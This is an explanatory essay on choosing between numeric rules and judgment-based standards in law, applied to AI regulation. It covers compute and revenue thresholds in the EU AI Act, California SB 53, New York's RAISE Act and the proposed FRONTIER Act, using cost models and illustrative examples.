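# Numeric Thresholds and Judgment-Based Standards in AI Regulation

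## What are rules and standards in law?

Lawmakers who regulate advanced artificial intelligence have to decide which models or companies a law covers and what those companies must do. They can decide either question with a number, such as an amount of computing power, or with a broad test, such as reasonable care, which officials and courts apply case by case. Legal theorists call a numeric test a rule and a broad one a standard. The theory is much older than AI, and its usual examples come from roads, parks and railway stations.

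### A speed limit and a reasonable speed

A 55 mph speed limit is a rule because the lawmaker fixes its content before anyone drives. A court needs to know only the car's speed to decide whether the driver broke it. Rain, an empty road or a good driving record makes no difference. A law against driving faster than is reasonable is a standard because someone has to work out its content when applying it. The court must find out how wet the road was, how heavy the traffic was and how far ahead the driver could see, and then decide what speed was reasonable. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, draws the same contrast with a 65 mph limit and notes that a person with good legal advice can know the boundary beforehand with reasonable certainty under a rule, but nobody can under a standard.

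*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) distinguishes rules from standards only by whether the law's content is decided before or after people act. A regulation that lists the substances no factory may release into the water supply is a rule. A ban on releasing "hazardous" substances is a standard, because a court decides only after the release whether the substance was hazardous. But if everyone knows that the court will rely on a recent government study of dangerous substances, factories can read the study beforehand, and the vague ban works almost as the list would. The wording of a law therefore matters less than how much people can find out about what it requires before they act, and published guidance can make a vague duty much more rule-like.

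Rules can also be more detailed than standards are in practice, though people tend to think of rules as crude and standards as subtle. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) treats the amount of detail in a law as a separate question from timing, and the later work explains why. Tax codes draw far more distinctions than a jury would if asked how much tax a person ought to pay. A standard allows the adjudicator to weigh everything, but this takes time and money, and nobody commissions extensive expert studies for an ordinary negligence suit over a modest sum.

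Rules and standards are the ends of a scale, and laws can move along it. If courts occasionally excuse a driver who sped to avoid a collision or to get a sick friend to hospital, the speed limit is still a rule, though a less pure one. If judges excuse speeding often and unpredictably, drivers can no longer tell what is allowed, and the limit becomes close to a standard even though the posted number hasn't changed. A standard can also become more like a rule. Korobkin imagines a law that requires landlords to provide "habitable" apartments. One court holds that an apartment without heat fails the test, and later courts treat that decision as settling the point. Heating is now covered by a rule, while leaking roofs and insects remain matters of judgment. Laws that list the relevant factors without giving them weights sit between the two ends, nearer to the standard, since people still cannot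 predict how a court will weigh the factors.

### Open texture

Even a plain rule has unclear cases. In the best-known example, the Oxford legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether roller skates, a bicycle or an aeroplane count as vehicles. In a 1958 article, Hart called the clear cases the core of a rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he used the term "open texture" for the way rules work smoothly in ordinary cases but at some point become indeterminate in their application.

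Hart argued that more careful drafting can reduce the problem but not remove it, because lawmakers are "men, not gods". They do not know every combination of facts the future will bring, so they do not fully know their own aims either. A council that bans vehicles has chosen quiet over cars and buses, but if nobody thought of a child's electric toy car, whoever first encounters one must decide whether quiet matters more than the toy. The council can gain certainty by fixing the meaning of "vehicle" in advance, but it then decides cases it has not yet seen.

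Hart also thought fixed rules suit conduct in which one easily recognised feature outweighs nearly everything else. His crudest example is killing, where the circumstances vary enormously but few of them change the verdict, and the law can list those few, such as self-defence, as exceptions. Where circumstances matter more, *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* describes two other techniques. A legislature can state a broad aim, such as a "safe system" of work, and leave an agency to write detailed rules for each industry. Or it can require due care and let courts decide afterwards whether a person took it. Due care at a crossing ordinarily means stopping, looking and listening, which is a small burden, but the delay could be serious if the car is carrying a man who is bleeding to death. Both techniques appear in AI law, as agency powers to revise numeric thresholds and as duties of reasonable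 care.

### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A rule can be clear and still give a bad result. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, a reply to Hart, asked whether Hart's ban on vehicles in a park would keep out a working military truck that local patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, finds the truck an unfortunate example because people can dispute whether a truck on a pedestal is still a vehicle. Fuller's other example, a ban on sleeping in railway stations, is clearer because sleep is a physiological state, which leaves little to dispute.

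A law that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station shows how a rule can be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. The law is evidently aimed at people who move in for the night and take up the benches. Suppose police arrest two men. One is a passenger who has fallen asleep sitting upright while waiting at 3 a.m. for a delayed train. The other has settled down with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. The rule is over-inclusive in that it covers the passenger, whom the lawmakers were not targeting, and under-inclusive in that it misses the man with the blanket, whom they were. Most rules have some of both faults, because the fact that triggers the rule only roughly matches the harm it is meant to prevent.

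Fuller thought that a judge faithful to the law could read "sleep" in light of the rule's purpose, as something like spreading oneself out to spend the night, and could therefore fine the second man and free the first. He held that no one can apply a rule without asking what it is for. Schauer replies that the truck is a striking case only because a truck is a vehicle and a bed of poppies is not. Words have meaning apart from a rule's purpose, so the letter of a rule can conflict with good sense, and a legal system has to decide whether its officials may depart from the letter. Schauer's reply seems right, and it matters more for numbers than for words. A judge can stretch "sleep" to cover a man with a blanket but can hardly read 55 as 50. Whoever writes a number into a law therefore has to provide ways to correct it, through exceptions, a second test or a regulator's power to add cases.

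### The AI terms

A numeric threshold is a rule that attaches legal consequences to crossing a stated number. For AI, that number has usually been training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Compute is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the totals are so large that laws write them as powers of ten, such as 10²⁵, a one followed by 25 zeros. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that laws use compute because models tend to become more capable as developers train them with more of it, and because developers can measure it fairly easily and estimate it before training starts. The paper also notes that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Each step adds a chance that a law will cover harmless models or miss dangerous ones.

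A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so the models that qualify change over time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, listed OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as frontier models in March 2025, and newer systems have since surpassed both. Each law also defines the category in its own way, often under a different name.

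The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties for the most capable general-purpose AI models, which it calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model belongs to this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which assessors judge with technical tools and benchmarks, or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A standard therefore defines the category, but in practice the compute threshold often determines which models belong to it.

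A compute threshold has a penumbra of unclear cases too. Comparing a total with the threshold is exact, but the rule must describe in words which operations count toward the total. Bommasani and colleagues note that newer practices require complex accounting, including distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another, and the large-scale use of synthetic data. Whether the operations that produced the outputs count toward the new model's total is the same kind of question as whether roller skates are vehicles.

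### Who is covered and what they must do

Every law on advanced AI has a scope, meaning whom it covers, and content, meaning what covered parties must do. People arguing over rules and standards often blur the two. Lawmakers can define one with a number and the other with a broad test, and older laws do this both ways. Bommasani and colleagues cite the American rule that banks with $250 billion or more in assets face heightened scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. A number sets the scope of that rule, and officials' judgment determines much of its content. American product-safety law limits lead to 100 parts per million in products intended for children 12 and under. That duty is a number, but coverage depends partly on a judgment about whom a product is intended for.

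An AI statute could likewise cover every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP but require only reasonable care from them. Another could let a regulator choose the covered developers by judgment but require incident reports within a fixed number of days. In the first statute, the objection that compute is a poor measure of danger concerns scope, while the objection that "reasonable care" gives developers no guidance concerns content. Changing the compute threshold would not address the second objection.

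A law's scope and content constrain each other because developers can measure different things at different times. A developer can estimate compute before training, but can measure a model's capabilities only once the model exists and its effect on the public only after release. A law that covers developers based on their number of users therefore cannot easily tell them how to handle training data, because training is over by the time they learn that the law covers them. Who applies the scope test also matters. Bommasani and colleagues warn, based on an earlier New York policy on AI, that a law may have little effect if the regulated company alone decides whether it is in scope.

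### The common view

Most discussions of whether to use a number or a standard start from a rough tradeoff in which numbers are easier to apply but also easier to get around. To apply a number, an official only has to check whether a known fact is present, and both sides can usually foresee the result. Whether this saves enough work to justify setting the number in advance depends on how often similar cases arise and how fast the facts change. To show how people can get around a number, Korobkin imagines a ban on noise above 100 decibels in residential streets after 10 p.m. A reveller could play his stereo at 99 decibels beside an open window, six inches from a sleeping neighbour, without breaking the law. Some people who used to be quieter may turn the volume up to the limit. A ban on unreasonable noise would cover all of these people.

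Standards are harder to exploit in that way, but they have other problems. Judges and officials make mistakes, or spend less effort on a case than a precise answer would need, so similar cases can come out differently. An adjudicator with a "personal agenda" can bend a standard, and Korobkin notes that errors in applying a rule tend to be more obvious and easier to correct on appeal. People subject to a standard also misread it. In one set of experiments he describes, subjects received the same facts about a lawsuit, but those playing the plaintiff thought the facts favoured the plaintiff, while those playing the defendant thought they favoured the defendant. A company that has to judge its own reasonableness is presumably open to the same bias. Many people also worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to use its discretion to benefit the industry it supervises.

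That is a fair statement of the common view, which later sections test against the record of AI law. One part already looks too simple, because people can influence the choice of a number as well as an official's judgment. The version of California's bill SB 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 10²⁶ FLOP model of 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes how, after critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators removed the performance test, which would have widened the law's reach over time. They also added a condition that training must have cost more than $100 million, which could only narrow its reach. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

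## When does it pay to fix a line in advance?

Working out what a law requires costs money, whether lawmakers do it once in advance or companies and courts do it case by case. In 1992 Kaplow analyzed how this difference in timing affects costs, and other writers have since refined and attacked his analysis.

### Kaplow's comparison

Rules usually cost more to make than standards. To set a speed limit, lawmakers must consider dry roads, wet roads and a range of speeds in advance, but if they only require a reasonable speed, they can leave those details to the courts. Standards usually cost more to use, and Kaplow counts the costs both to people who interpret the law before acting and to adjudicators who later apply it to their actions. Lawmakers pay to write a rule only once, so the writing cost per use falls as people use the law more often.

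Eric Posner's *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* sets out Kaplow's model as a series of cases. In the simplest, nobody looks up the law before acting, whether it is a rule or a standard. The legislature then compares the one-time cost of making a rule with the cost of judging each accident under a standard, multiplied by the expected number of accidents. Suppose the research for a rule costs $2 million, and judging an accident costs a court $100,000 more under a standard than under a rule. The rule pays for itself after 20 accidents. If the legislature expects only three, it should enact a standard.

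If people take legal advice before acting, the legislature must add their legal bills to the cost of the court cases. The total then depends on how often anyone needs to know what the law requires. Companies may consult a law thousands of times even if it never produces a lawsuit.

People may also get legal advice about a rule but not about a standard, because reading a number in a statute costs less than studying past cases to predict what a court will do. A rule then improves conduct as well as saving money, since more people know what precautions to take. This benefit is probably small among the largest AI developers, whose lawyers will study a vague duty as carefully as a clear one. It is larger for a small company that wants to know whether a law aimed at frontier models applies to it.

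Rules also save money in disputes. Korobkin relies on the economic model of litigation, in which two sides go to court only if the plaintiff expects a larger award than the defendant does. A clear rule brings their predictions closer together, so more disputes settle.

Before Kaplow, Ehrlich and Richard Posner (Eric's father) classified the costs of legal rules in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974). Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, loosely adapted their classification into four headings: how many people comply, how many cases the law wrongly catches or misses, what the law costs to make and what it costs to apply. Diver counts the cost of getting lawmakers to agree as part of the cost of making a law. Precise wording brings out disagreements that vague wording would hide, so he expects legislatures and multi-member agencies to favour open-ended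 wording. A legislature might therefore write "reasonable care" into an AI statute because all its members can vote for it, even if a number would cost everyone less in the long run.

### A simple inequality

These costs fit into one line. A rule is the better choice when

n × L × (s − e) > F

Here n is the number of times people use the law each year, and L is the number of years before the rule goes out of date. The saving per use, s, is what companies and officials save on interpretation and argument because the answer is already fixed. The added cost of error, e, is how much more harm the rule's wrong answers do per use, on average, than a standard's would. F is the extra cost of writing the rule. The left side is what the rule saves over its life, and the right side is what the rule costs.

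The term e is a difference because standards produce mistakes too. Diver points out that making a law clearer may only substitute "errors of misspecification for errors of misapplication", meaning that lawmakers put the line in the wrong place instead of officials misreading a vague standard. If officials would misread the standard often enough, e is negative and the rule is more accurate.

The two examples below illustrate the inequality with invented figures, in millions of dollars. One concerns a law's scope and the other its content, specifically whether a developer's safeguards are adequate.

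| | Which models the law covers | Whether safeguards are adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per year (n) | 200 | 20 |
| Life of the rule in years (L) | 3 | 1 |
| Saving per use (s) | 0.1 | 1 |
| Added cost of error per use (e) | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Saving over the rule's life, n × L × (s − e) | 48 | 4 |
| Extra cost of writing the rule (F) | 10 | 50 |
| Better choice | Rule | Standard |

In the scope example, somebody has to decide 200 times a year whether the law covers a model. Each time, a numeric threshold saves $100,000 in legal and technical work but adds an average of $20,000 in errors. Over three years the net saving is $48 million, and the rule costs $10 million to write. The rule would still be worth writing if the threshold lasted only one year, which would save $16 million. It would also be worth writing, though only just, if errors cost four times as much, which would reduce the three-year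 saving to $12 million.

Deciding whether safeguards are adequate is a harder question that comes up less often. A rule would save $1 million per use by replacing a long expert inquiry, but it would often be wrong, because the right safeguards depend on the model and on how people use it. After subtracting the cost of those errors, the rule saves $4 million in its single year, and it costs $50 million to write. Even if it caused no extra errors, its 20 uses would save only $20 million. If e were larger than s, each use would add to the loss.

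One weakness of the scope result is that e is an average, which a rare disaster can dominate. Suppose that once in 10,000 uses a compute threshold misses a dangerous model that a standard would have caught, and the model causes $1 billion in harm. That adds $100,000 to the average error cost per use, raising e from 0.02 to 0.12, which is more than s. The rule is then worse than the standard no matter how often people use it. Anyone who thinks frontier models could cause harm on that scale should therefore care much more about which models a threshold misses than about the legal fees it saves.

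People can also overestimate s. In *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, Muchmore argues that uncertainty about the facts, and about how the law applies to those facts, is so common in daily life that uncertainty about the law itself matters less than people usually think. This seems right for safeguards. A developer that doesn't know whether its model could help someone build a weapon still won't know after a legislature writes a precise rule. It seems less right for scope, where a developer can estimate its training compute quite well and mostly needs to know where the line is.

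### Diver's three tests

Diver's work is the most useful guide to e because he breaks the quality of a rule into three parts. A rule's words should have a settled meaning for the people it addresses (transparency), people should be able to apply it to a real situation without too much effort (accessibility), and it should produce the conduct the lawmaker wanted (congruence).

His example is the American rule that made airline pilots retire at 60. Assume the lawmaker wants a pilot to stop flying once the risk of accidents outweighs the cost of finding and training a replacement. The lawmaker could ban everyone from flying commercial aircraft once they turn 60. This rule is very clear, but it grounds many pilots who are still safe and may leave some unsafe younger ones flying. The lawmaker could instead ban any pilot who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident", which sounds much closer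 to the aim but means different things to different people. Or the lawmaker could publish tables that combine factors such as age, experience, blood pressure and eyesight. The tables might be objective and accurate, but they would be hard to use.

Diver doubts that any compromise avoids these tradeoffs. If the lawmaker keeps the age limit but exempts healthy pilots, someone has to define "healthy", and the same three problems return. Processing exemption requests may also use up much of the time and money the age limit was supposed to save. Adding a list of unweighted factors to "unreasonable risk" helps only a little.

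Lawmakers writing AI rules have much the same three options. A compute threshold resembles the age limit, a duty to avoid unreasonable risk resembles the second version, and a long schedule of required tests and safeguards for each type of model would resemble the tables. Diver suggests a way to compare such drafts, though he warns that the results would be expensive and imperfect. A researcher could give hypothetical cases to a sample of the people a law addresses. The share of answers that match what the lawmaker wanted would measure congruence, the share of people who agree with one another would measure transparency, and the time they spend answering would measure accessibility. A legislature could run this test on compliance staff at AI companies before passing a bill.

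According to Diver, the law also tends to use clear rules where people can easily hide a violation, as with unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals, because such rules make enforcement easier and evasion less attractive. By the same reasoning, a fixed deadline suits a duty to report AI incidents. He expects vaguer tests for licences, because officials must predict future conduct, often on a large and complicated matter such as whether a new competitor should enter a market. Such decisions are rare and the applicant has a lot at stake, so accuracy matters more than speed. Driving licences are the exception, because officials issue huge numbers of them and each one matters little to society. Judging a frontier developer's safeguards is much more like deciding on market entry than issuing a driving licence.

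### Conduct that changes quickly

The other variable that can make a rule a bad choice is L. Landes and Posner's *Legal Precedent* treats past court decisions as a kind of capital that, like machinery, loses value as conditions arise that the judges did not foresee. A number in a statute loses value in the same way. Korobkin gives the example of a safety device that is too expensive to be worth installing one year and cheap enough the next. A rule that excuses manufacturers from installing it is right in the first year and wrong in the second, and amending the rule costs money. A standard that requires every cost-justified precaution is right in both years without amendment.

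A rule that will soon be outdated can still be worth having if revising its number is much easier than setting it in the first place. Lawmakers can then update it often, which matters for AI because training methods change quickly. But someone has to make the revisions, and until they do, people rely on the wrong number.

John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, proposes a different answer, in which the law uses both specific rules and broad principles but makes the principles binding. He published a general theory of legal certainty in *Rules and Principles* (2002) and makes the argument for tax in *Making tax law more certain*. He accepts that rules give certainty where the subject is simple and stable. In complex and fast-changing areas, he would have the legislature enact overarching principles, including one against avoidance, and then write a set of rules for each of perhaps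 a dozen of the most common business arrangements, with an explanation of how the set serves the principles. If a rule and a principle conflicted, the principle would prevail, so the rules would work as official examples.

In terms of the inequality, Braithwaite wants most of s without much of e. Companies in common situations can easily follow the example, and finding a gap in it gains a company nothing because the principle still binds. But nobody can rely on the rules completely. The scheme also depends on judges who are willing to let a principle override a specific rule, and Braithwaite expects some of them to go back to putting rules first. He therefore wants judges, practitioners and the wider community to develop a shared sense of what the principles mean. For AI, that shared sense would have to form while the technology is still changing, which makes the scheme harder to run in the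 kind of area he designed it for.

### Where the numbers come from

Eric Posner doubts that lawmakers can do these calculations. To use Kaplow's model, a legislature would need to know how much it costs to write a rule, enforce a standard, and get legal advice, and how likely an accident is both when people know the law and when they don't. If it holds hearings thorough enough to find all this out, it will also learn what the best rule is and might as well enact it. If it holds narrower hearings, it first has to decide whether they are worth their cost, which requires another calculation of the same type, and so on without end.

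He adds that lawmakers don't behave as the model implies. Courts follow earlier cases, and legislatures mostly copy earlier statutes, including foreign ones. A legislature that copies another's compute threshold keeps F low but also copies any errors in that threshold.

Posner grants that a model can usefully show what matters even when nobody can measure it, though he thinks this defence may fail for rules and standards. He seems too pessimistic, because a lawmaker often needs to know only which of the two is better. In the safeguards example, the rule was worse even with no extra errors, so a legislature confident about n, L and F could ignore e. Posner's objection is much stronger for close cases, and for cases such as the missed dangerous model, where the answer depends on a small probability that nobody knows.

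### When companies know more than the regulator

Kaplow assumes that the cost of complying with a law is public knowledge. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, drop that assumption. In their model, each company knows its own costs, and the regulator has only an estimate of how costs vary across companies. A regulator that writes a rule must rely on that estimate, while one that announces a standard can first watch what companies do, infer their costs and then decide what to require.

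Their example is the amount of capital a bank must hold, which protects the public by making the banking system safer. Some banks can raise more capital cheaply and others can't, but a regulator writing a rule has to set one level for all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that higher capital at each bank is worth $2 million to the public and costs a low-cost bank $1 million and a high-cost bank $4 million. The regulator should require high capital only if it thinks more than two-thirds of banks are low-cost, because at two-thirds the average cost is exactly $2 million. If it guesses the proportion wrong, it may set the wrong rule. Under a standard, the regulator decides later, so it can first see how many banks raised their capital in anticipation and learn something about the real proportion.

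Getting that information costs money, because some banks will do more than the regulator ends up requiring, while others will do less and have to catch up later, which costs more than doing the work at the start. High catch-up costs therefore count against a standard. But they can also make the banks' behaviour more informative, presumably because they give low-cost banks a strong reason to act early, so the banks that hold back are more likely to have high costs.

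Standards work less well when one company is large enough for its behaviour to shape them. Suppose the only bank has low compliance costs but chooses low capital anyway. By the time the regulator looks, raising it would cost $2.5 million, more than the $2 million it is worth, so the regulator lets it go, as the bank expected. A rule announced at the beginning would have secured the higher level for $1 million. When there are many small banks, no single one can do this, because its behaviour barely changes what the regulator infers about the rest. Kotowski and colleagues conclude that standards do best when the regulator is very unsure about costs and complying later is cheap, and that rules do better when a few companies can manipulate the outcome and complying later is expensive.

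An AI developer could do the same. If a law requires reasonable safeguards, the developer could do little during training and later argue that retraining the model would cost too much. That argument is weaker for safeguards that are cheap to add after release, such as monitoring how people use a model. So there may be a case for fixing in advance the duties that apply before and during training, even if other duties stay open-ended.

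The model makes rules look better than they are by assuming that strategic behaviour cannot affect them, because the regulator sets them before companies act and enforces them perfectly. In practice, companies can lobby over a rule while lawmakers are writing it, as the amendments to SB 1047 showed, and look for ways around it afterwards.

### Korobkin's behavioural critique

Economic models also assume that people respond rationally to law. Korobkin keeps the comparison of costs but relaxes that assumption, and he thinks psychological biases affect rules and standards differently. Besides the tendency to read a vague duty in one's own favour, he points to hindsight bias, the habit of seeing an outcome as more predictable than it was. Under a standard, a judge or jury usually decides what precautions were reasonable after something has gone wrong. A jury that knows a model helped cause a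 disaster may think any developer should have seen it coming. Companies that expect this may take more care than the law intends, or take it in the wrong places. A rule fixed beforehand leaves less room for hindsight bias, though its author can make other mistakes.

The form of a law can also change what people believe they are entitled to, and so what they want. A developer just below a compute threshold may come to see its exemption as a right and resist losing it more strongly than it would have resisted a vague duty imposed from the start. This would make the threshold harder to revise, and the inequality accounts for that difficulty only if someone thinks to include it.

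Korobkin's remaining point is that rules and standards differ in how well they signal a community's norms. He observes that a standard can be cheaper to follow than a complicated rule if it only asks people to do what others in their trade do. If the test is whether dumping is reasonable, a manufacturer that wants to dump waste near houses must study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the alternatives. If the test is what other manufacturers do, it only has to check their practice. This works only where there is an established practice to copy. Frontier AI has few developers and its safety practices are still changing, so a duty to follow industry custom would give them less guidance than it gives manufacturers.

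### Do a few developers weaken the case for rules?

On Kaplow's reasoning, having so few developers favors a standard over a rule, at least for the content of the law. If ten developers each make two major safety decisions a year, the law is used 20 times a year, as in the safeguards example. With the other figures unchanged, a rule would need 250 uses a year to pay for itself, which would take 125 such developers. The few companies involved can also afford good lawyers, so they would learn little from a rule that they wouldn't find out anyway.

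Scope is different because companies that turn out not to be covered also use the test. Every company that trains a fairly large model needs to know whether it is covered, and its investors and customers may need to know too. In the scope example, the rule breaks even at about 42 uses a year. Ten developers checking four times a year would fall just short of that, but a few dozen companies near the line would easily exceed it.

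Having only a few regulated companies also favours rules, in a way that Kaplow's model leaves out. Kotowski and colleagues found that standards are easiest to manipulate when a few companies are large relative to the market, which describes frontier AI well. By the inequality, a rule in the safeguards example becomes the better choice if strategic behaviour under a standard does more than $2.3 million of harm per decision, because 20 decisions would then save the $50 million the rule costs to write. That threshold is large compared with the legal bills but very small compared with the harm that lawmakers worry about from frontier models. However, a rule that locked in the wrong safeguards could also easily do far more than $2.3 million of damage per decision.

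So the number of developers matters less than it first seems. When a law covers thousands of small cases, avoiding paperwork and argument can be reason enough to fix a line in advance. When it covers a few very large ones, that benefit is minor, and the choice depends mostly on whether lawmakers writing in advance or officials judging later would make worse mistakes.

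## Which numbers trigger duties in AI law today?

Most of the numbers in AI law determine whom the law covers. Lawmakers usually set a threshold for training compute, mostly 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ in the United States. A developer that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sells it in both places therefore has extra duties in Europe and may have none in the United States. Several American texts also set thresholds for revenue or spending on AI.

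The European thresholds come from the EU AI Act's *Article 51* and from guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025. In the United States, states have acted before Congress, which has passed nothing comparable. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as the policy group Center Forward (2026) reports, and New York and Illinois have similar laws. The main House proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, proposed its own scope in its *Advanced AI Framework* in June. The table also includes Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, because it used the 10²⁶ threshold before the other American texts did.

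| Instrument | Quantity | Line | What follows from crossing it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines on the EU AI Act | Training compute of models that generate language, or images or video from text | 10²³ FLOP | The Commission treats the model as general-purpose: documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of training data | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Cumulative training compute | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of high impact capabilities: model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Applies since August 2025 |
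| California SB 53 | Training compute | 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Training compute and yearly revenue | 10²⁶ and $500 million | Also a published framework for managing catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Training compute and yearly revenue | 10²⁶ and $500 million | Safety protocols and prompt incident reports | Takes effect January 2027 |
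| Illinois SB 315 | Training compute and yearly revenue | 10²⁶ and $500 million | Similar duties, plus third-party audits | State law |
| South Korea, decree under the AI Basic Act | Cumulative training compute, with further criteria | 10²⁶ FLOP | Risk assessment and risk management over the system's life | In force since January 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, base tier | Training compute | 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports and incident reports | House bill |
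| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Compute, plus revenue and AI spending over 36 months | 10²⁶, over $50 million and at least $1 billion | Also a published framework and a yearly independent audit | House bill |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | The same | 10²⁶, over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by a licensed outside body | House bill |
| Anthropic's June framework | Compute, plus yearly AI revenue or AI research spending | 10²⁵, and over $500 million or over $1 billion | Testing, published risk reports, independent evaluation, security | Proposal |
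| US Executive Order 14110 | Training compute | 10²⁶ operations | Reports to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |

The EU's 10²³ threshold has the least legal force of any number in the table. The Commission treats it as an indication that a model is general-purpose, and a model above it can still fall outside that category if it performs only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech. The 10²⁵ threshold has more force because it is in the Act itself, although a developer may try to show that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk category.

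The three state laws use much the same terms. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that recent state laws define a frontier model by the 10²⁶ threshold. *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws* reports that New York's duties apply to model makers with more than $500 million in revenue. Illinois added the audit requirement, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed its bill.

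### Where 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ came from

The EU's threshold came out of a dispute over whether to regulate general-purpose models at all. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no separate rules for them. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted duties for every developer of a foundation model, while in November France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The December deal put light duties on general-purpose models and heavier ones on the few with systemic risk, and the 10²⁵ presumption roughly indicated which models those were. The Commission said at the time that the threshold would cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini, which were among the strongest models then available.

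The negotiators appear to have chosen the number to fit models they already knew about, with little sign that they derived it from a measured level of danger. Diver expected lawmakers to avoid precise wording because it brings out their disagreements. Here a number may have helped the negotiators agree, since each side could see roughly which companies would bear the cost.

The American threshold is a few weeks older. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how Executive Order 14110 attached reporting duties to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to computing clusters above a certain capacity. No publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ when Biden signed the order. His officials were preparing for the next generation of models, whereas the European negotiators wanted to regulate the current one. The order also set a threshold of 10²³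 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The EU's threshold for general-purpose models is also 10²³, but it serves a different purpose.

Crossing the American threshold was also more expensive than crossing the European one. Harned cites a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that training a model would cost $7 million to $10 million with 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million to $100 million with 10²⁶. At those prices, many funded startups could cross the European threshold, but only a rich company could cross the American one.

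After the order ended, the threshold of 10²⁶ operations still appeared in American bills with very different requirements. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Utah's HB 286 paired 10²⁶ operations with $500 million in revenue. It died in the state senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

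The repetition fits Eric Posner's point that legislatures mostly copy. A shared figure lets a developer count its compute once and know where it stands in several states. The drawback is that laws taking effect in 2026 and 2027 use a figure that already appeared in a 2023 order.

### Compute and revenue together

A compute threshold alone would impose the same duties on a small startup and Google if they used the same amount of compute to train a model. SB 53 therefore adds a revenue threshold. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and report serious safety incidents. Only a developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates, must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

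The compute threshold excludes rich companies that don't build frontier models, such as a retailer with billions in sales and a modest customer-service model. The revenue threshold excludes developers that train very large models but would struggle to pay for a compliance department.

California's legislators arrived at the revenue figure by bargaining. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) added a test of $100 million in yearly revenue to avoid overburdening smaller startups. The committee recorded that by September the bill's supporters had raised the figure to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. Anthropic's revenue figure also rose. *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, an earlier Anthropic proposal, suggested about $100 million in revenue or about $1 billion in research or capital spending, and the company's June 2026 framework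 uses $500 million for revenue.

Revenue is also a poor measure of what a developer can afford, because an AI company can raise billions from investors before it sells anything. According to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, the June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act applied only to developers with at least $50 million in revenue the year before, and its heavier duties only to those with $500 million. A later post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, calls the resulting gap the "Ilya loophole", evidently after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars without a product. The post credits the FRONTIER Act with fixing it. The base tier now has no revenue condition, and a test of AI spending helps to set the higher tiers.

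The fix is only partial, because under the FRONTIER Act a large developer must have had both $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over the preceding 36 months. A lab that spent $12 billion in that time but sold nothing would pass the top tier's spending test and still have only the bottom tier's duties. Anthropic joined its two money conditions with "or", so either is enough.

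Three invented companies show how much this wording matters. Assume that each offers its model in Europe as well as in America.

| | Startup: 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, $20 million yearly revenue, $100 million yearly AI spending | Lab: 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, no revenue, $4 billion yearly AI spending | Retailer: 10²⁴ FLOP, $50 billion yearly revenue, $200 million yearly AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Presumption of systemic risk | Presumption of systemic risk | General-purpose duties only |
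| California | No duties | Basic duties | No duties |
| FRONTIER Act | No duties | Basic duties | No duties |
| Anthropic's June framework | No duties | All duties | No duties |

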